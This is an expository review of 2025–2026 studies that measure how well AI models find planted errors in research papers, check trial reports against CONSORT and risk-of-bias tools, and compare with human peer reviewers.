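In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report a detection rate of 99 percent. Between January and April 2026, their project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies such as taxes and subsidies. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so they tested whether AI models could do it. They listed the types of errors such papers can contain in the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), then measured how often 80 combinations of models and settings detected errors of these types.

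For example, a paper might state that it used US Census Bureau data, analysed them with a particular kind of regression, and found that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points (p = 0.02). Each statement is either true or false, so a good checker should be able to catch a false one.

The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, found around 30 percent of the errors about 18 months before the study. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found 99 percent. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for finding a fifth fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

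The 99 percent detection rate applies to papers with a single known error, and detection got worse when a paper contained more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert check whether the reported errors were real, but they did this for an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest detection rate when they chose it. The precision of the model that reached 99 percent is therefore unknown. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers a person still needed to check.

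*SciReview*, a test presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows how much false alarms can affect a model's score. Experts wrote realistic research texts, and a specialist in the field added a few conceptual errors to each and explained why they were wrong. The specialists avoided errors that a reader could find by looking up a fact, and errors that made the text incoherent. GPT-5.4 had the highest average detection rate, at 62 percent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When a single false alarm disqualified a whole run, GPT-5.4's score fell by 52 points to 10 percent. Gemini, which started with a lower detection rate, fell by at most 17 points, to 45 percent. The experts also rated Gemini's reviews the best overall.

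Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences. They first had an AI model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. For example, if a paper's main claim is that a new method is more accurate than an old one, the result that supports this claim would be one step away in the network, and a detail of the computer set-up might be several steps away. The team then made copies of each paper and planted one contradiction in each copy, at a different distance from the main claim.

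Their own reviewing system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times. It outlines the paper, takes detailed and critical notes, and then writes the review. It caught more than 70 percent of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. All the systems caught fewer contradictions the further these were from the main claim.

Researchers have planted errors to test AI models since at least 2023, at first by inserting a few by hand into short papers. *FLAWS* (2025) took the method to full conference papers and concentrated on whether a model could identify an error and locate it in the text, rather than on whole reviews. Three broader tests followed in 2026:

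- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, ranging from econometrics to genomics.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers.

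| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Models | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's team | Reports of randomised trials | 14 types of common flaw in trials | 15, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 53–96% |
| Hamroun | 200 articles from 20 leading journals | One methodological or statistical flaw per article | Two proprietary, two open-weight | 17–60.5% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | AI-generated economics papers | One error per paper in the main test | 80 combinations of model and settings | Up to 99% |
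| *SciReview* | Research texts written by experts | A few conceptual errors per text | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 62% |
| Teo and colleagues | 257 AI conference papers | One contradiction per copy | Claude Sonnet 4 and several GPT models | Over 70% for main claims, best system |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Papers from eight subject areas | Errors in mathematics, claims, reasoning and experiments | Six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 12–72% |
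| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning | Four errors per copy, from subtle to blatant | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11–81% |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 10 errors per paper, including omissions | GPT, Claude and Gemini models, two commercial tools | 30–71% |

The rates for Zubeldia and colleagues cover the three models without extra software. The tests differ in so many ways that the table can't show why one rate is higher than another. Comparisons within a single test, where researchers changed only one thing, give better evidence.

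### Newer and better models

CRED provides the clearest evidence that newer models find more errors, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested models from different dates on the same list of error types. Detection rose from 30 to 99 percent in 18 months, which is larger than the gap between Hamroun's best model and Rust's, so the date of a test matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which led Rust's table, are newer than the models in most of the other tests.

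A newer model does not always score higher, though. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors and the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 59. Litvak warns against reading much into a gap of a few errors. Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments, 227 against 310, so it may have been more selective. Among OpenAI's models, the newer GPT-5.5 found 66 or 71 errors, depending on its settings, and the older GPT-5.4 found 56 or 60.

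Models from the same period can also differ widely. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence instruction to write a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. The range was just as wide on the machine-learning papers. Hamroun's range of 17.0 to 60.5 percent is therefore about what we would expect from several current models writing ordinary reviews.

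Training a model on human reviews does not necessarily make it good at finding errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested OpenReviewer-8B, an open-weight model trained on about 79,000 reviews from AI conferences. It found less than 2 percent of the errors, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. This may be partly because it is much smaller than the leading models. But reviews also discuss many things other than errors, so a model that learns to imitate them may learn little about checking a paper.

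### Asking for a review or asking for errors

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested how much the instructions matter. They gave each model either the one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on how to check a paper's citations, mathematics, numbers and general consistency.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
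|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The detailed instructions helped the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, most. It gained 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 gained less than one point in astrophysics and 17 in machine learning. A strong model seems to do much of the checking without being told, at least in some fields. With a concise version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, more than with the full 978 lines.

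The effect was larger for Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which Claude can also open files and run code. Its detection rate rose from 28.8 to 61.0 percent in astrophysics and from 34.4 to 73.3 percent in machine learning. Records of the astrophysics runs show that the rate rose more because Claude Code wrote and ran 21 programs to check calculations when it had the detailed instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, it had the same tools but read each paper and replied without running any code.

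A model could also find more errors simply by making more comments. On the machine learning papers without planted errors, the detailed instructions raised the share of comments that were false alarms for all three models, to between 11.5 and 22.7 percent. In astrophysics, the share rose for Claude Opus 4.7 but fell for GPT-5.5, from 8.7 to 3.4 percent. Extra comments can't explain the gain for GPT-5.5, at least. Even in machine learning, it made only 69 comments on the clean papers with the detailed instructions, compared with 131 without them, and its false alarms fell from 12 to 9.

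The detailed instructions both ask for errors and explain how to find them, so the experiment can't show which matters more. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested an instruction closer to a simple request. Two open-weight models reviewed 165 papers submitted to an AI conference and found 12.1 percent of the verified errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper's content nearly doubled the detection rate, to 22.2 percent.

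Results also depend on the software that guides a model through a paper. Nguyen and colleagues compared OpenAIReview, a program that takes the model through a paper one passage at a time, with a single request to list all the paper's issues. At each passage, OpenAIReview gives the model a fixed list of checks and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, so the model can detect when a passage conflicts with something many pages earlier.

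OpenAIReview raised the detection rate of GPT-5.5 from 59.8 to 71.6 percent and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, from 31.0 to 55.8 percent. It helped more with faulty reasoning than with altered formulas, probably because a reader can often spot a wrong symbol without going back to earlier pages. But with a different reviewing program called "coarse", DeepSeek-V4-Flash found only 20.7 percent of the errors, fewer than with a single request.

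Teo and colleagues similarly found that the choice of model and the way their system used it both contributed to its lead. Their system ran on Claude, while the systems they compared it with ran on GPT models. To test whether the model alone explained the lead, they put the same Claude model into one of the rival systems. That system then caught considerably more contradictions, but their own still did much better.

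These experiments are strong evidence that results differ between tests partly because researchers ask the models to do different things. Hamroun asked for peer-review reports, so the same models might have found considerably more flaws if asked to list errors. Rust's team may have asked for such a list.

### Easy and difficult errors

The errors Litvak first planted were too basic to separate the models, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Another removed statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported everything they measured. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether they had measured other things and left out the results they didn't like. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions like these.

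Omissions are not always hard for AI models to find, however. The missing sample size calculation and ethics approval make up about 14 percent of the errors in each of the BMJ's manuscripts. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only 4 percent of the errors overall, so it caught at least 70 percent of these omissions, even if it missed no other errors. This may be because standard guidance on trial reports lists both items, so models check for them. A general checklist would not include something as specific as a psychology paper's sentence on how its authors calculated a score. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it.

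Subtle errors are also harder to find than blatant ones. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, and almost every system found a larger share of the more severe ones. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make a set of percentages add up to more than 100. The strongest systems still found between 57 and 73 percent of the subtle errors, and the ranking was much the same at every level. An easier set of errors would therefore raise scores without changing the ranking much.

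Some tests are deliberately difficult. *SciReview* tried candidate errors on several leading models and used the results to sort the errors into easier and harder groups. This makes the test more useful for comparing strong models, but its scores are a poor guide to how many errors a model would catch in ordinary papers.

A planted error can also be too slight to count as a real flaw, and a model is then right to ignore it. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments, checks for this. Human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the planted flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. This check would be especially useful for a test like Hamroun's, which needed flaws suited to many fields.

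The effect of the research field is less clear. With detailed instructions, all three models in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues did 14 to 20 points better in machine learning than in astrophysics. With the one-sentence request, the difference was at most about 7 points. But a Claude model planted the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model planted the machine-learning errors, so the machine-learning errors may have been easier to catch.

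Results on citation errors suggest that knowledge of the field does affect how many errors models catch. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58 percent in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also did better in machine learning on errors that should have required reading the cited paper, which suggests that they knew the machine learning literature better. They might also know randomised trials better than other kinds of medical research, since many textbooks and guidelines describe the common flaws of trials, but none of these tests makes that comparison.

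Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues tried their system on the withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy had collected, and it found at most 26 percent of the problems that had led to the withdrawals. Planted contradictions may be easier to find because some fit poorly with the surrounding sentences. When Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 of them, the readers thought 34 percent had this problem. But most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the planted contradictions were in AI papers, so the difference in field could also explain much of the lower detection rate.

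The number of errors in a paper is unlikely to explain why Rust's models did so well. The previous section suggested that a model might search more thoroughly when a paper has 14 flaws, but in CRED, detection fell when a paper contained several errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found no measurable sign that blatant errors made others in the same copy harder or easier to find. However, neither study used papers with nearly as many errors as the BMJ's.

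### Strict and lenient scoring

GPT-5.4's score on SciReview fell from 62 to 10 percent when the same reviews were scored under a different rule. The lower figure measures how much a model finds when it must make no mistakes at all. That standard is probably too strict for a journal, because an editor can ignore one groundless comment in an otherwise useful review. It makes more sense when nobody will check the model's findings before acting on them.

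False-alarm penalties can't explain the gap between Hamroun and Rust, because neither detection rate includes one. Differences in how closely a comment had to match the planted error could matter more. The withdrawn papers show how large this effect can be. One author withdrew a paper because of "a flaw in Lemma 9" (a lemma is a minor result used to prove a larger one). The system built by Teo and colleagues had called the proof unconvincing, particularly the complicated algorithm in Lemma 9. The AI judge did not count this as a match because the review did not identify exactly the same problem.

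Teo and colleagues then told the judge to accept comments that raised a similar problem. The detection rate rose from 16 to 26 percent for their own system and from 6 to 18 percent for a rival, AgentReview. Neither rule is clearly right, because under the strict one the judge rejects comments that would have led the author to the error, and under the lenient one it may count vague doubts about the right part of the paper as detections.

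The choice of rule matters less when the answer key describes each error precisely. Zubeldia and colleagues had three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, vote on whether each review had found each error. All three agreed in 93.5 percent of cases. When the judges were unsure or divided, one of them rechecked the case with the full paper, which overturned only 2.7 percent of all verdicts. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right, and the team checked them against a person on only one paper. Still, the agreement suggests that precise answer keys, like the one Rust's judges used, leave little room for leniency.

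Detection rates also depend on whether a test pools findings from several models or reviews. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 errors, but all the systems together found 93. Nguyen and colleagues raised the rate from 71.6 to 83.3 percent by combining six models. Different models evidently miss different errors. Repeating the same model seems to help much less, since Litvak ran each of the general models three times and found no additional errors. Teo and colleagues counted a contradiction as found if any of four reviews mentioned it, so their main figures are not directly comparable with a single review's score.

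The systems that found the most errors in Litvak's test also tended to comment the most. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. With another setting, it found 66 errors with 704 comments, or about 70 per paper. The lowest-scoring tool, Reviewer3, found 30 errors with about 12 comments per paper. Litvak did not check whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct, so they could identify real flaws in the original papers, be trivial or be wrong.

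### Explaining the gap between Hamroun and Rust

The instructions could explain most of the gap between the weakest models in the two experiments. Hamroun's weakest model found 17 percent of the flaws, and Rust's found 53 percent. If detailed instructions had helped Hamroun's model as much as they helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would have found between 42 and 57 percent.

Detailed instructions can't explain the whole gap between the best models. They raised GPT-5.5's score by at most 17 points. The same gain would take Hamroun's best model from 60.5 to about 78 percent, still 18 points below Claude Opus 5.5. The rest probably comes from stronger models in Rust's experiment, easier errors, or both. Rapid progress on CRED makes stronger models a plausible explanation, although Hamroun's models were also current. The errors in Rust's experiment were familiar, which may have made them easier to catch,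 but nobody has compared the difficulty of the two sets.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing Rust's 15 models on Hamroun's altered articles, asking once for an ordinary review and once for every methodological error. If Claude Opus 5.5 still found more than 90 percent of the errors with the second request, the difference would come mainly from the models and their instructions. If it found only 60 or 70 percent, the familiar flaws in the BMJ's test papers would explain much of the 96 percent result.

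## Checking trial reports against medical checklists

Medicine has standard tools for finding many of the flaws that the BMJ planted in its test papers. The CONSORT checklist lists what a trial report must state, and reviewers use risk-of-bias assessments to judge whether a trial's methods could have distorted its result. Several teams have asked AI models to apply such tools to real trial reports and compared the answers with experts' ratings. Because the flaws in these reports are real, the tests are more realistic than those with planted errors, but they depend on the experts being right.

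### The two tools on one example

Allocation concealment means hiding the list of upcoming treatments from the people who enrol patients in a trial, so they can't steer patients towards or away from a treatment. Suppose a trial compares a new painkiller with an old one, and a computer has randomly listed which drug each successive patient will get. If the nurse enrolling patients can see which drug comes next, she can steer frail patients away from the new one even though the list is random.

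*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contains the current CONSORT checklist, which has 30 items. Under item 18, authors should describe how they implemented the random list that assigned patients to treatments, for example through a central telephone service or sealed envelopes, and how they concealed it. A paper that openly describes a bad method can still satisfy the item. Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT is not meant for judging a trial's quality.

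Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, now in a version called RoB 2, judges a trial's method. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the assessment into three steps. The assessor first answers "signalling questions", such as whether the researchers concealed the list of treatment assignments until they had enrolled and assigned each patient. Possible answers include "probably yes" and "no information". Fixed rules then turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five areas, such as randomisation. Finally, the trial as a whole generally gets the worst of its five ratings.

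Here is how the two tools would treat three versions of the painkiller report, if the groups looked alike at the start:

| What the report says about the list | CONSORT item 18 | Risk of bias from randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone service revealed each patient's drug only after enrolment | Reported | Low |
| The list hung on the wall of the enrolment office | Reported | High |
| Nothing | Missing | Some concerns |

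If a trial report says that the list of upcoming treatment assignments was posted on a wall, it meets the CONSORT item on allocation concealment because it describes what was done. The trial still fails the risk-of-bias assessment, since staff enrolling patients could see which treatment came next. A report that doesn't mention concealment fails the CONSORT item, but the risk of bias is uncertain because the researchers may have concealed the list and forgotten to mention it.

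### Finding what a report leaves out

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 AI models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, could check 150 trial reports against the 2010 CONSORT checklist, which has 37 sub-items. Two trained methodologists rated each report, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The experts judged 70 percent of the items adequately reported, 15 percent missing or inadequate, and 15 percent not applicable to the trial.

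The team scored the models by F1, which combines precision and the detection rate in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

If a report lacks 10 checklist items and a model lists 8 as missing but is right about only 4, the model's precision is 50 percent, its detection rate is 40 percent and its F1 is 0.44. F1 is high only when precision and detection rate are both high.

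Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.89 on items that the reports contained. On missing items, the best model, GPT-5 mini, scored only 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. Without reading the papers, a checker could score 0.82 on the reported items by marking every item as reported. Marking every item as missing would score 0.26 on the missing items, higher than GPT-4o's score.

The instructions may have hurt the models' performance. He and colleagues asked the models to list the items that were missing or not applicable, and counted everything else as reported. An item that a model never checked was therefore counted the same way as one it had checked and found.

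Older models did better in two studies that required a verdict on each item. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, gave the model the whole article again for each item and asked for its reasoning as well as a decision. On 50 trial reports, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.89, GPT-4o-mini 0.86 and GPT-4o 0.84. These scores almost certainly measure how well the models identified reported items, because the published precision and accuracy are consistent only if the scored class makes up about three-quarters of the total. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's F1 on unreported items would be roughly 0.7, compared with 0.4 for marking every item as unreported.

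The other study, *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models* by Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo, used 50 trial manuscripts from the BMJ as submitted, before peer review. Three models had to fill in the whole CONSORT table and copy out the text where each item appeared. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with a human expert on 93.4 percent of the items it decided, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 92.9 percent and ChatGPT-4o on 65.3 percent.

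The abstract also gives each model's sensitivity, or detection rate, without defining what the models had to detect. Judging from the figures, it was something true of about 15 percent of items, presumably that they were missing from the trial reports. If so, Gemini caught 97.6 percent of the missing items, ChatGPT-4o 61.3 percent and Claude 56.1 percent. Claude almost never called a reported item missing, whereas ChatGPT-4o did so about a third of the time. These rates somewhat overstate how well Gemini and Claude did, because Gemini gave no decision on 12 percent of the items and Claude on 20 percent. Also, only one person made the reference ratings.

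The set-up probably matters a lot, because GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-5 at this task. The form of the instructions is the most likely explanation, but the papers and the experts' standards also differed.

Scores also depend on the model. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three models scored the same 20 immunology trials with the same prompt. ChatGPT-4o gave them an average of 81 percent of the possible points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55 percent. A journal that required 90 percent would have passed five of the papers using ChatGPT-4o's scores and none using either of the other models' scores.

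Nobody rated those 20 trials by hand, so the study can't show which model was right. An earlier version, *Large Language Models for Detecting CONSORT Guideline Compliance*, tested a partly different set of models and argued that the match between their scores and the 60 to 70 percent compliance found in previous research "validates their accuracy". The published abstract no longer makes this argument, which was weak because a model can get the average right while misjudging individual items.

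### Why omissions differ from errors

A reader who knows that an allocation list should not be posted on a wall can spot that error on reaching the sentence that describes it. To find an omission, the reader has to look for the missing item. Confirming that it is absent means checking the whole manuscript, whereas a single sentence can show that it is present. The BMJ manuscripts averaged 49 pages.

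He and colleagues found that models often mistook a description of how researchers generated a random list for evidence that they had concealed it. The two topics usually appear side by side and share much of their vocabulary, so a model that looks for relevant words will find some even when the report doesn't describe concealment.

In *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*, Kniffert, Kathoefer and colleagues had AI models check 52 life-science papers for ten good research practices. The models were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a single human reviewer, but they showed the same tendency to answer yes, making more mistakes when a paper did not report a practice. A public review of the study names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the best model. The team had refined its prompts on 37 of the 52 papers, so the 90 percent may be somewhat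 too high. Accuracy also ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the practice. Overall accuracy can hide the bias towards yes, because if 90 percent of papers report a practice, a model that always answers yes is 90 percent accurate but finds no omissions.

GPT-4o-mini erred towards no, rather than yes, in a study by Srinivasan and colleagues. When it marked an item as present, it was right 97 percent of the time, but it missed 23 percent of the items that were there. A different prompt or model can evidently reverse the bias, so a journal would need to measure it for its own set-up.

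Experts sometimes disagree about how to score an item that a trial report doesn't mention, such as changes to the trial's methods after it began. He et al. count this as an omission and list "not applicable" among the models' most common mistakes. Srinivasan et al. hold that if nothing changed, there was nothing to report, and they fault their model for calling the item unreported. They excluded four such items from their main analysis. A model could therefore give the same answer in both studies and be marked wrong in only one. The 2025 checklist settles part of this disagreement by including the words "if relevant" in its item on why a trial ended.

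Much of the difficulty may lie in finding the relevant sentences. Jiang, Ying and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 119 detailed questions about reporting in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*. It reached an average F1 of 0.856, compared with 0.764 for always choosing the most common answer. In the same team's follow-up, *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.822 when a smaller, specially trained model first picked out the relevant sentences, and 0.893 when experts picked them. It scored only 0.476 working from the full text, although that test covered just ten questions and ten articles.

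### Judging risk of bias

Studies of risk of bias mostly report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If the raters agree on 80 percent of trials and chance alone would give 70 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on 200 trials. The models' kappa with published human ratings was between 0.27 and 0.39 with Cochrane's original tool, and between 0.06 and 0.13 with RoB 2, which is barely better than chance. When the team repeated the RoB 2 assessments, each model's kappa with its own first answers was only between 0.34 and 0.52.

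Most of the models were stricter than the human reviewers. They rated most trials as having at least some concerns, partly because they could not find the trials' published plans, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. But supplying the human rating for the area that depends on those plans did not improve overall agreement, so the models must have been stricter in other areas too. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) found the same strictness in ChatGPT o3, which rated 34 percent of 50 trials as high risk, more than the human reviewers did.

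Models tend to answer yes on reporting checklists, but on RoB 2 they tend to rate trials more harshly than human reviewers do. One possible reason is that RoB 2 leaves more room to give a trial the benefit of the doubt. An experienced reviewer who reads about a large trial run by a specialist unit may answer "probably yes" to the question about allocation concealment, even though the paper doesn't mention it. A model that answers "no information" will rate the same trial worse.

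Some studies found better agreement. The older *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* reported that ChatGPT gave the correct assessment 84.5 percent of the time with a modified version of Cochrane's tool. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tried a newer tool, ROBUST-RCT, on nine studies. Agreement with a human consensus, measured with Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but AC2 often gives higher values than kappa when most ratings fall into one category.

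*A new peer reviewer?* (Lettner, Ostojic and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 with an experienced reviewer and a less experienced one. All four rated 13 orthopaedic trials on a 13-question checklist from JBI, an organisation for evidence-based healthcare. The models gave the same rating as the experienced reviewer about 82 or 83 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the less experienced reviewer. The abstract gives the models' agreement with the experienced reviewer as 64 and 68 percent, but these figures are correlation coefficients.

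The larger difference was in serious disagreements, where the expert answered yes and the other rater answered no, or the reverse. ChatGPT-4 had 15 of these in 169 ratings and DeepSeek-R1 had 13, while the less experienced reviewer had 4. In about two-thirds of the models' reversals, the model was stricter than the expert. Each model disagreed with the expert about allocation concealment in 5 of the 13 trials. The models agreed with each other 91 percent of the time, so a second model would often have repeated the first one's mistakes.

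GPT-4o did about as well as beginners in one study. *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials in Otolaryngology* (Olsson, 2026) reports a crossover study in which two second-year medical students appraised 12 trials with and without GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o also appraised the trials alone. Two specialists graded the appraisals blind and found no significant difference in correctness, completeness or overall quality. With two students and 12 trials, the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

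Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see whether a model's ratings followed from its own answers to the signalling questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 87.6 percent of its ratings matching what the rules prescribe. But each trial gets five ratings, and multiplying Gemini's success rates in the five areas gives a 47 percent chance that all five match, close to the 45 percent the team reports for consistency from start to finish.

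Journals could avoid that problem by asking the model only the signalling questions and having a short program apply the rules. This would not help with faulty judgement of the evidence. In a separate test with Cochrane's original tool, even when models found the right passage, they gave the wrong rating in 19 to 40 percent of cases.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in any of these studies. None of the studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which did best in Rust's experiment. Detection of planted errors has improved so fast that the low scores of models from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how well those two would check trial reports against a checklist.

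### How far experts agree

A model can't agree closely with experts who don't agree with each other. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014), two sets of human reviewers rated the same physical therapy trials with Cochrane's original tool. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk, while the outside reviewers rated only 31 as high risk. The kappa for agreement between the two groups on the overall rating was 0.02.

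Raters who work together agree more, probably because they settle on shared conventions. *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* (2011) reported agreement of 0.41 among raters working on the same asthma review.

| Who rated the trials | Tool | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Raters within one asthma review | Original | 0.41 |
| Cochrane reviewers and outside reviewers | Original | 0.02 |
| Trained human reviewers, according to Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | 0.15–0.20 |
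| Four AI models and published human ratings | RoB 2 | 0.06–0.13 |
| ChatGPT o3 and the original reviewers | RoB 2 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT o3 and a new human panel | RoB 2 | 0.33 |

The last two rows are medians from Gandhi and colleagues. The same answers from one model agreed more than twice as well with one group of people as with the other. The human range on RoB 2 is 0.15 to 0.20, so the models' 0.06 to 0.13 is a much smaller failure than it first appears.

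Agreement also depends on the question. For allocation concealment, kappa was 0.54 in the asthma review, while *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* (2019) found 0.82 between separate reviews of the same trials. Those separate reviews agreed no better than chance on the blinding of patients and staff. Reporting questions are generally easier to agree on. Jiang's two experts averaged 0.78 on a related measure, Gwet's AC1, but only 0.33 on whether authors had planned their adjusted analyses in advance.

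These disagreements limit what a comparison with experts can show. Suppose the experts' ratings are right for 80 percent of trials. A model that judged every trial correctly would agree with them only 80 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent would count as the model's mistakes. Any model that scored higher would have to share some of the experts' errors. Planted errors are better evidence in this respect. If a researcher rewrites a paper to say that the allocation list was posted on a wall, the paper contains that flaw whether or not a panel of experts would agree.

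## Blind comparisons of whole reviews written by AI and by people

Besides finding errors, a good review tells authors which problems matter most and how to fix them, and it helps the editor decide whether to publish. To compare AI models with people on the whole job, several teams have asked scientists or editors to rate reviews of the same manuscripts, usually without telling them which ones an AI model wrote. The ratings are experienced readers' opinions, with no answer key to check them against, and the teams' results conflict.

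### Rating 2,960 criticisms one at a time

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers. Seventy-three of the papers came from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. Only 14 were in the health sciences. The journals had published the human reviewers' reports, and the manuscripts had been posted online before peer review, so the AI models could read the same version as the human reviewers.

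GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers. They could open the supplementary files, read the authors' computer code and search the web, but the team blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't find the published paper or its reviews. Each model could make at most five criticisms of a paper and had to support each one with quotations. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged almost nine per paper.

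The scientists rated papers from their own subfields. For each criticism, they first decided whether it was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they scored its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For example, a complaint that a trial had no control group fails the first step if the methods section describes one. A correct complaint about a typo passes the first step but gets only 1 for significance. After rating all the criticisms of a paper, each scientist picked the best and worst of its human reviews.

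| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

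All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer did, but their correct criticisms were more significant. In the last column, which combines the three ratings, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. The other two models' leads over the best human were small enough to be due to chance. All three clearly beat the worst human reviewer.

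The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. A reviewer with that limit will leave out typing errors, which raises the share of criticisms that are significant. Counting the good criticisms instead of taking their share reverses the result. The totals work out to about 5.0 correct, highly significant and well-supported criticisms in the best human review of a paper, and about 2.4 in GPT-5.2's.

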